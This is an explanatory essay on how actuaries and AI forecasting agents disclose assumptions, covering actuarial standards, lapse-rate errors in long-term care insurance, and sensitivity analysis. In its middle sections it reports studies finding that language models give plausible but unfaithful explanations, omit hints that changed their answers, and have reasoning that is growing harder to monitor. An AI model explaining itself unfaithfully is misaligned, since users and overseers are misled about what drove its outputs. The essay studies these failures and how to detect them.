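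would remain after 20 years at the assumed rate, compared with

1,000 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 818

at the actual one. An insurer could face more than twice as many policyholders of claiming age as it had planned for.

Insurers set out such assumptions in the actuarial memoranda they filed with state regulators. The regulators' main test was a minimum loss ratio, which typically required insurers to expect to pay out at least 60% of premiums in claims. This protected customers from high prices but did not catch assumptions that made a policy too cheap. An insurer that assumed a 1% lapse rate would also have had to charge more than its competitors. The policyholders who faced steep premium increases in old age because of the mistake had never seen the memoranda.

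In 2000 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which writes model rules for the states, changed the test in its model regulation to require actuaries to certify that premiums would remain sufficient even if experience turned out moderately worse than expected. The change did not help with policies already sold. In January 2018 General Electric, which had reinsured many of them, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would put about $15 billion into its insurance business over seven years. The lapse error accounts for only part of these sums, because claims had also cost more than expected and interest rates had fallen.

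The UK standard might have helped, because it requires actuaries to highlight the circumstances in which a material judgment should be reviewed if a decision based on it will persist for some time. For example, the actuary could have stated in a memorandum that the insurer must reconsider its premiums after two years of lapses below 3%. At the assumed 5% rate, 50 of 1,000 long-standing policies would lapse in the first year, compared with ten at a 1% rate, so an insurer with a few thousand policies could have noticed the error quickly. But the rule only requires the actuary to highlight the circumstances, and the insurer would still have had to act on them.

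### When an AI system does the work

Suppose an actuary signs a report on the 16.7 million dollar reserve after an AI agent chose the 4% lapse rate and wrote the spreadsheet. The standards cover the actuary, whatever they imply about the agent. Under the US texts, the report should give the two rates, the method, the purpose and any material weakness the actuary knows of, but it might not have to mention the agent. Actuaries must disclose reliance on someone else's model when their ability to understand it is limited, and any actuary can follow this formula. An actuary who accepts the 4% and takes responsibility for it doesn't have to disclose who or what proposed it.

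Disclaiming responsibility for an AI system's assumptions would be harder. The rules on assumptions that someone else chose refer to another "party", but neither the 2010 text nor the 2024 draft defines that term, so it is unclear whether an AI system could be one. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which handles complaints against US actuaries, warns that actuaries can't avoid responsibility just by stating that they relied on someone else, and that they need to do their own review for reasonableness and consistency. The clause on experts doesn't let them disclaim responsibility either, because it refers to the "individual or individuals" on whom the actuary relies.

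An actuary who uses a vendor's learned predictor clearly has a duty to disclose that reliance, because the actuary can't follow the predictor's internal numbers. The actuary should also try to learn what the predictor's output is most sensitive to. The same would apply to a language-model forecaster, if it counts as a model. Some of its sensitivities are already documented, such as the effect of slanted instructions, which Bertran and colleagues measured. An actuary who knows of such results should disclose the weakness.

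The UK text is stricter in two ways. In the US, an actuary with a basic understanding of someone else's model can proceed after disclosing that they relied on it, while *TAS 100* requires the actuary to understand the model. A UK report should also describe the process behind each material judgment. If the agent made the judgment, the actuary can pass on the reasons it gave, but those reasons may not have produced the choice.

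None of these standards specifically requires actuaries to disclose the name or version of an AI system, the instructions it received, the number of times they ran it or the spread of the results. Changing only the version can change the method, as Gao and Xiao found with two models from the same company. An agent's log would contain much of this information, but the 2010 US standard does not require actuaries to disclose material from their files beyond what belongs in the report.

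The UK duty to describe alternatives comes closest to filling this gap, though the Council did not write it with agents in mind. The agents that Miao and colleagues tested each fitted 100 models and reported one. The other 99 would be considered alternatives if an actuary had fitted them, but if an agent fitted them and the actuary saw only the final report, it is unclear whether anyone "considered" them in the sense meant in *TAS 100*.

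## Whether an AI's stated reasons explain its forecast

Disclosure depends on an author who can report the assumptions behind an estimate. Actuaries do this imperfectly, but one who chose a 4% lapse rate can usually explain where it came from. A language model will also give reasons for its forecast when asked. These reasons usually read well, but they may have had little influence on the forecast.

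An AI's explanation of its forecast can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the forecast. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a chief executive will leave within a year at 12%, and explains that it raised a 10% base rate because of the company's poor results. If the 12% came from a newspaper column the system found in a search, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a user who disputes the 10% is disputing a number that didn't affect the forecast.

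Grading whether an AI's stated reasons are plausible is much easier than grading whether they explain its forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, uses a language model to grade the reasoning behind forecasts. The top mark goes to reasoning in which every probability follows from the stated evidence and weights, so an invented explanation could earn it. Xu and colleagues warn that unfaithful reasoning is particularly difficult to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is made.

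### Planting a cue

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's explanation with its internal reasoning, so they test whether the explanation mentions an influence they can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert favors answer C. If the answer changes from A to C, the cue probably changed it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers then check whether that reasoning mentions the cue. If it supports C without mentioning the cue, it is unfaithful.

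Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

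Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer gets a less faithful account of how the model reached it. These rates are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

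Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles. The model's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This complicates disclosure. Users need to know about assumptions that helped as well as those that did damage, because an assumption that helped once may not help the next time.

Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found some unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

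### Whether newer models explain themselves better

Cue tests reveal less about newer models, because the cues change their answers less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave a model a description of a patient, for example, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second AI then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the second AI's errors that the explanation removes:

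(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so an explanation from another capable model could have provided most of the benefit.

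Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting AIs got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle fit the first answer, and only the second answer revealed that GPT-5.2 did not apply it consistently.

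The evidence on more recent models is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor for misbehavior than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

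None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman want one because cue tests miss some failures. A model may need the written text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the calculation, or the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. Testers can look for these failures by altering or rewording the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. But all such tests are indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that they can't be checked against a gold-standard measure when nobody knows the model's real reasoning.

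### Tests on forecasts and risk estimates

The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They took a small language model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast events from news articles, and removed one article at a time from its prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary reruns. Chance may explain some of these cases, since each probability was an average of only three runs. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would have had little reason to think the article mattered.

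When the researchers added a misleading article instead, its influence was much easier to see in the reasoning. The article changed the forecast and was mentioned in the reasoning on 81% of 489 questions, and changed the forecast without being mentioned on only 2.5%. The model was easy to mislead, but a user who read the reasoning could have noticed the bad source and discounted the forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same either way, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the reasoning therefore seems to have supported an answer the model would have given anyway. Both models are small by current standards, and reasoning may matter more in larger ones.

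The evidence on risk estimates is older and weaker. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small models estimate the chances that companies would go bankrupt, borrowers would repay loans and financial workers' licenses would expire. They also asked each model whether a given input, such as a company's profit, would raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, and compared the replies with the effects they measured by varying the inputs. When the prompt also asked for a reason, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 29%, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

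The researchers suspect that the replies depended on what the inputs' names suggest (profit sounds reassuring) rather than on how the model used the inputs. But they asked about each input in general, not about its role in a particular estimate, and the models' estimates were little better than chance. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of loan defaults, treats a model's stated reasons as claims to check against measured effects, which seems the right approach elsewhere too.

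### Making the AI show a calculation

Another approach is to require the AI to build its forecast in steps that a reader can inspect. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that forecasting agents typically list evidence on both sides and then give a number without showing how the evidence led to it. Their system, AuditForecast, makes the agent complete a structured report in three stages.

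First, the agent looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, names it, finds its inputs and calculates a base probability. One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The agent used a standard model of share prices, with a current price of $296.71, a typical daily movement of 1.53% and no expected trend. This gave a base probability of 23.6%.

Second, the agent looks for factors the model leaves out. It has to explain why each one is outside the model and merge any that share an underlying cause. For Apple, it listed weak overnight stock-index futures, the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and strong company results combined with a share buyback.

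Third, the agent gives each factor a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The multipliers apply to the odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

final probability = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

The base odds that Apple's shares would close above $300 were 0.236 ÷ 0.764, or about 0.31. Multiplying these by 0.85, 0.78 and 1.12 gave odds of about 0.23, which is a probability of 19%. Three AI research agents that gave their forecasts in prose put the probability at 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares did not close above $300, but this is only one example, selected by the developers, so it is weak evidence.

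The full test covered 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. These are the Brier scores (lower is better) with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model:

| Source of questions | Number | Plain search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a prediction market | 562 | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| FutureX, a forecasting benchmark | 49 | 0.127 | None | 0.092 |

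AuditForecast beat the plain agent on all three sets and the market on both sets that had one. Two smaller models also did better with it, but lost to the market on Kalshi. Every question resolved within a week, and many were about share or cryptocurrency prices, for which standard models exist. On 369 questions about whether a price would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the added factors improved this only to 0.094. On Polymarket's sports questions, the system scored 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The results are therefore good evidence for starting from a conventional model where one exists, but weaker evidence for the approach on other questions, where the agent has to estimate the base probability from its own reading of the situation.

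### The judgments that remain

Suppose the question is whether a company will cut its dividend this year, and a model based on similar companies gives a base probability of 30%. The agent adds three factors: falling sales (1.5), a cut in the company's credit rating (1.5) and a public promise to maintain the dividend (0.8). The base odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.429, so

0.429 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.771

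and the probability is 0.771 ÷ 1.771, or about 44%. But the rating agency may have cut the rating because sales were falling. If the two factors reflect one cause and count only once,

0.429 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.514

and the probability is about 34%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and the ten-point difference depends entirely on whether the factors are independent.

A multiplier of 1.5 for falling sales means that such falls are 1.5 times as common among companies that go on to cut their dividends as among those that don't. To multiply this by a figure for the rating cut, the agent needs to know how much more common rating cuts are among companies that later cut their dividends, counting only companies whose sales have already fallen. If 90% of those companies suffer a rating cut whether or not they later cut the dividend, the right multiplier is 1. If rating cuts are somewhat more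 common among those that do, it might be 1.2, which gives a final probability of 38%. Few agents, or people, will have data this specific. In the Apple forecast, the agent described one effect as "modest" and another as "moderate", and turned these into 0.85 and 0.78 without any data on how often such signs precede a fall.

Cao and colleagues found that checking factors for independence helps. On questions where the check had led the agent to merge factors, removing it raised the average number of factors from 1.1 to 2.6 and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104. But some double counting remained even with the check. The measured rate was 5.8% with one AI judge and 8.7% with another, so the judges differed somewhat in what they counted as overlap.

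The base probability can also hide a judgment. In a published report on a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals, the agent gave both teams' win rates and a standard formula for combining them. Together these give the Mariners a 34% chance, but the report's base probability is 47%. The agent had pulled the win rates toward 50% because the season was young, and the report doesn't give the size of that adjustment. After multipliers for home advantage and pitching, the final forecast was 56%. Starting from 34%, it would have been 43%, which would have made the Cardinals the favorites. (The Mariners won.)

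The developers used the reports to audit the system after the events, focusing on share-price questions. The agent calculated the base probability with the same type of model in 91.8% of these forecasts, but it varied more in whether it used past prices, option prices or both to estimate the size of price movements. An AI judge then searched for what had happened and assessed each factor. It found that 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and 66% were of reasonable size. Far more were too strong than too weak.

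The judge knew how each question had turned out, which makes some factors look more important than they seemed beforehand. A single outcome can also rarely show whether a multiplier of 1.12 should have been 1.3. The audit is more convincing about omissions. For share-price questions that resolved on April 22, news of an Iran ceasefire was a major driver of the market. The agent often mentioned the news in its search summaries but included it as a factor in only about half of the forecasts. Where it left the news out, someone reading a prose forecast might still have assumed that the news had affected the number, but AuditForecast's report showed that it had no multiplier.

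A structured format can still leave assumptions unjustified. The developers also tried a looser format in which the agent listed evidence, weighted each item and chose how to combine them. It almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted the weights. The calculation was explicit, but it included no justification for starting at 50%.

### Whether the calculation has to match the AI's reasoning

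An agent could settle on 44% first and then choose multipliers that produce it. This is a realistic worry, given the finding that a model often gives the same answer without reasoning, and AuditForecast's report could not rule it out.

One reply is that the user doesn't need to know whether the stated reasons explain the forecast. A reader can challenge an actuary's 4% lapse rate without asking whether the reserve formula describes how the actuary thought. Similarly, a reader who doubts that Apple's past failures to stay above $300 mean anything can replace the 0.78 multiplier with 1, which raises the forecast from 19% to 23%. The multiplier is a declared assumption whatever led the agent to choose it, and so are the named inputs in an AI-built model.

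This reply is persuasive for everything that appears in the calculation, but less so for what is left out, such as a rejected base model or a news story that influenced the agent's choice of multipliers. A neat calculation may also make a guess look better founded than it is. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs a forecasting agent not to run calculations on invented inputs, because "a guess passed through a simulation remains a guess".

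Records that a system keeps while it works can partly show how it reached its forecast. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stores the markets it scanned, the candidates it filtered out, its probability estimates and its adjustments for evidence, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterward. Such a log can show that the agent considered an alternative and dropped it, but the reason the agent gives for dropping it is still only a stated reason.

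### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to read a network's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, to predict whether the Eternis model's forecasts would be correct. The best-calibrated probe's estimates missed the observed frequencies by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 points for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93%, for instance, were correct only 70% of the time.

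A probe also picked up influences that the written reasoning left out. When the researchers removed or added articles, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. If the probe's reading shifts and the written reasoning doesn't, an auditor could treat that as a warning that the reasoning is incomplete.

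A probe's warning does not identify the assumption behind a forecast. The probe showed only that the model's internal estimate had shifted; the researchers knew which article had made the difference because they had removed it themselves. The probe could not show that a forecast rested on a 10% base rate, or that the model had treated two related factors as independent. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial systems usually lack. These probes were trained on thousands of forecasts whose outcomes were already known, and an insurer estimating a 20-year reserve does not have such data.

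## Sensitivity testing and what it can reveal

A user who doubts an explanation can instead change something in the model and see whether the estimate moves. This works on neural networks as well as spreadsheets, and the user can do it before the outcome is known.

Sensitivity testing means rerunning a model with changed assumptions. The Actuarial Standards Board treats it as a check that the output changes as an actuary would expect. If a lower lapse rate reduced the reserve in the earlier example, the formula would contain a mistake. The test also shows the intended user which assumptions a decision depends on.

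Scenario and stress tests also rerun the model with changed inputs. A scenario test changes several inputs together to represent one coherent situation. For example, interest rates might fall to 4% and lapses to 2% because policyholders can't find better returns elsewhere. The reserve would then be $30.5 million instead of $16.7 million. A stress test uses conditions severe enough to threaten the institution, such as interest and lapse rates of 1% for all 20 years, which would require a reserve of $67 million. The Financial Reporting Council lists sensitivity tests and scenarios, including extreme ones where appropriate, among the common ways to find out when a model is reliable.

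### Varying the reserve

This table shows how the reserve of 16.7 million dollars changes when the lapse rate, the interest rate or both are lower (in millions of dollars):

| | Interest rate 5% | Interest rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate 4% | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Lapse rate 1% | 30.8 | 37.3 |

The lower interest rate alone adds 3.5 million to the reserve, and the lower lapse rate alone adds 14.2 million. If these effects added up, both changes together would give a reserve of about 34.3 million, but they give 37.3 million. The extra 3 million is an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The lower interest rate raises the reserve by 21% with either lapse rate, which is 3.5 million when the reserve is 16.7 million but 6.5 million when it is 30.8 million. A board that saw only the two separate tests would underestimate what the insurer needs if both assumptions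 are wrong.

### Measuring how much each input matters

A table is enough for two inputs. For twenty, analysts can let all the inputs vary at once, run the model thousands of times and work out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. The most widely used measures of this kind, according to *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017), are the Sobol indices. Each input has two:

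first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, Xᵢ is one input, X₋ᵢ is all the other inputs, E is an average and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input alone. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every other input. The difference between the two indices measures the input's interactions with the others, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains, and an input has no influence only if its total index is close to zero.

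If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, the lapse rate has a first-order index of 0.90 and a total index of 0.91. The interest rate has indices of 0.09 and 0.10. These values depend on the ranges the analyst chose. The lapse rate's indices are so high partly because it varies by three percentage points and the interest rate by only one.

### Changing one input at a time

Many analysts change one input at a time and keep the rest at their central values. To see how this can mislead, suppose the actuary adds the missing link between lapses and interest rates as an input. A link of two means that the lapse rate rises two points above 4% for each point that interest rates rise above 5%, and falls in the same way when they fall. This table compares it with the original formula's link of zero, again in millions of dollars:

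| Link | Interest rate 6% | Interest rate 5% | Interest rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 16.7 | 30.5 |

An actuary who tests the link alone, keeping the interest rate at 5%, finds that the link makes no difference. Testing the interest rate alone gives a reserve of 13.8 to 20.2 million. Only changing both shows that the reserve could be anywhere from 9.0 to 30.5 million. If interest rates of 4% and 6% are equally likely, and so are the two values of the link, the link has a first-order index of 0.03 but a total index of 0.25, which means that nearly all of its influence comes through its interaction with the interest rate.

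Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) represent all combinations of three inputs as a cube. One-at-a-time tests can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the tested points lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten. This doesn't matter if the model is linear, because the inputs' effects then add up, but few analysts check whether their model is linear.

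Saltelli and colleagues also suggest why modellers still change one input at a time. The cause of any change in the output is then obvious, and the model is less likely to crash. A less defensible reason is that varying every input may produce a wider range than the client wants to see.

### Sensitivity auditing

Sobol indices cover only the inputs that someone included and the ranges that someone gave them. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends the test to the whole modeling process, including the choice of model and the way its sponsors framed the question. Their seven rules are, in plainer words:

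1. Check whether the mathematics clarifies the issue or merely impresses people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
3. Check whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty in the inputs.
4. Find the assumptions that matter before they cause trouble.
5. Be transparent.
6. Make sure the model addresses the right question.
7. Explore all the assumptions together.

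In one of their examples, the Health Council of the Netherlands reported in 2000 that childhood leukemia was fairly consistently associated with living near overhead power lines. The government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would account for if the association were causal, and the institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, out of about 110.

Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind this estimate, some of which the institute's report did not state. A workshop that included experts from the institute ranked the assumptions by their likely influence. The assumption that the lines cause leukemia at all, which the government had built into its question, ranked highest. The workshop also found that the most problematic assumptions were in figures the institute had borrowed from other disciplines, such as the increase in risk for exposed children. A conventional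 test would have varied those figures without examining how researchers in those disciplines had arrived at them.

An audit of this kind has no pass mark, and its findings depend on who takes part. It is useful because it produces a longer list of things to vary.

### What nobody thinks to vary

The main limit of sensitivity testing is that it covers only what someone thought to vary. Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method works only if analysts have identified every source of uncertainty, "which is in most cases impossible to prove".

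Testing the right input helps little if the range tested is too narrow. The long-term care insurers that assumed a 5% lapse rate could have tested 4% and 6%, which would have looked prudent, and still missed the actual rate of about 1%.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a common formula for pricing bundles of mortgages used a single number for how closely defaults on different mortgages were related. Analysts estimated that number from a short period of rising house prices, when few mortgages defaulted together. Someone who tested only values consistent with that period would have concluded that the bundles were safe.

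### Testing a learned predictor

A learned predictor has no lapse rate to change, so analysts vary the data it receives. In a Financial Reporting Council example, an actuary considering a complex car insurance model wants to understand how it responds to its inputs.

One tool is the partial dependence plot. The actuary sets every driver's age to 20, leaves their other details unchanged and averages the predicted claims. Repeating this for every age gives a curve, which might show that predicted claims fall until age 60 and then rise. The plot is one of the few ways to show readers a pattern the model has learned, which an expert can then dispute. But the average can hide opposite effects. If more engine power raises predicted claims for young drivers and lowers them for older ones, the plot for engine power could be flat. The actuary in the example also plots individual cases, which would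 reveal this.

Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs. The same method can divide the change of about 20.7 million in the reserve when the interest rate and lapse rate assumptions are both lower. If the interest rate changes first, it accounts for 3.5 million and the lapse rate for 17.2 million. If the lapse rate changes first, it accounts for 14.2 million and the interest rate for 6.5 million. Each assumption's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 5.0 million for the interest rate and 15.7 million for the lapse rate.

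With dozens of inputs, software can't try every order, so it has to approximate. It also has to estimate the prediction without a given input, usually by substituting values from other records. The Council warns that Shapley values assume the inputs are independent. In car insurance they aren't. The software may combine one driver's age of 18 with another driver's 25 years without a claim, creating a driver who can't exist. The training data contain no such driver, so the prediction may be arbitrary, but it still affects the Shapley values. Partial dependence plots have the same problem, and the usual interpretation of Sobol indices also requires independent inputs. Tools for finding hidden assumptions can therefore depend on independence, the same assumption that caused trouble in the reserve.

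The actuary in the example treats these tools as models with their own limitations. The actuary recommends the fourth most accurate of five candidate models, partly because explaining it requires fewer of these tools.

All of this tests a predictor that someone has already trained. Example 9 in the same guidance deals with whether different training would have produced a different one. An actuary is developing a neural network to estimate national death rates and decides to:

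- retrain it on other data that should show similar trends, and check that the results are broadly similar
- see how the results change with very different data, possibly synthetic, that simulate a shock
- compare its projections with those of an established mortality model
- vary the training settings, and check that the results don't change disproportionately
- change the weight given to deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic

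The actuary also sets limits on how far the data or predictions may change before someone has to review the whole model.

In the report, the actuary tells the user that the model is stable but leaves out the detailed results, because they might obscure more important information. Leaving them out is reasonable for the training settings, which few readers could judge. It is harder to defend for the weight given to the pandemic years, since many readers will have a view on whether those years help predict future deaths. If that weight is a material judgment, the UK standard would expect the report to show how much it affects the results.

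### Asking a language model again

The simplest test of a language-model forecaster is to ask it the same question again. Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast five times on each of 50 questions. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the probability, a measure of how much the runs typically differed from their mean, averaged 4.1 percentage points across the questions.

A low median variation between runs can hide large swings in individual forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compares models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Across six runs, the median standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for every model. But DeepSeek usually answered exactly 0% or 100%, and on 21% of the trials tested it switched between the two across runs.

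Some researchers report stability as a share of the variance, which can also make forecasts sound more stable than they are. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and differences between the responses accounted for about 96% of the variance. If the forecasts had an overall standard deviation of 10 points, repeated forecasts for the same response would still have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

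Rewording the question tests something different, because the meaning stays the same but the input doesn't. The results from 2026 vary a good deal with the kind of change:

- Ordinary paraphrases left the answers equivalent in at least 93.8% of cases in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026). Presenting the same information in a different order did so in only 70.8% to 81.3%.
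- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to judge which job tasks are exposed to automation. Rewording its instructions in three ways changed the yes-or-no answer for 11% to 16% of 1,000 tasks, though most of the changes were small.
- In *KairosAgent* (2026), a language model describes the shape of a data series and a separate component makes the forecast. Paraphrasing the descriptions changed the average squared error by at most 0.002, on errors of about 0.4 to 0.6.
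- *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested advice rather than forecasts. Stating the same odds as a chance of gain or a chance of loss changed the category of advice in 34% of cases. Stating both probabilities reduced this to 7%.

The last result suggests that an easy precaution is to give an AI system both the 70% chance of success and the 30% chance of failure.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave a more optimistic assessment, describing robustness to prompts and logical consistency as "already reliable and largely mature" in most models. But it measured robustness by whether calibration stayed the same when the prompt changed, and calibration can stay the same even if some individual forecasts rise and others fall.

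### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A forecaster's probabilities for related events must also be consistent. Suppose it gives an event a 62% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening. These add up to 107%, so at least one is wrong. Someone who trusted both would pay 62 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and 45 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses 7 cents either way.

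Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a score, based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the event has probability p and its opposite has probability q, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 62% and 45% it is about 0.005. The researchers count a check as failed at 0.01, roughly the score for 50% and 60%, because forecasts always vary a little between runs. The pair in the example would therefore pass, despite the guaranteed loss.

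The test used ten rules to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. One requires the same probability for two wordings of a question. Another requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%. A third requires the probability that A and B both happen to equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the checks on opposites and on rewording.

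Consistency is useful partly because it can hint at accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes. Forecasters that broke the rule about A and B more often also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 in two sets of questions. The check on opposites was a poor guide, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers tested only a few forecasters, and better models may do better at everything. A forecaster can also pass the checks on opposites and rewording perfectly by answering 50% every time, whatever the question.

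More recent forecasters are still inconsistent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to web searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points. They then compared several remedies. In this table, negative numbers are improvements:

| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum-to-100% rules |
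|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a language model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | −86% |

If random variation between runs were the only cause, averaging ten runs should have removed at least two-thirds of the violations. The rest probably occur because the forecaster finds different evidence, or weighs it differently, when the question changes.

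The table also shows that forecasts can become perfectly consistent and less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, and changing both to 45% makes them consistent. But if the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the change made the first forecast, which was correct, five percentage points too high.

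Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a harder kind of consistency. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and that its report is 90% likely to be true if so and 50% likely if not. The probability that the report is true should then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

so a model that answers 65% when asked directly is contradicting itself. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by less than 2 percentage points. Other models did worse, especially when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") rather than numerical. These were short puzzles with all the evidence supplied, so they don't show that the same models would be as consistent after searching the web separately for each question.

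Asking in three wordings also let Potash separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist, so asking again would not help. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a user can treat a large gap as a warning even without knowing the right answer.

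### Rerunning an AI-built model

An AI-built model has ordinary inputs, so the tests on the reserve apply to it directly. To test the agent's other choices, someone has to rerun the whole analysis with different ones. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis, and agents greatly reduce the work it takes.

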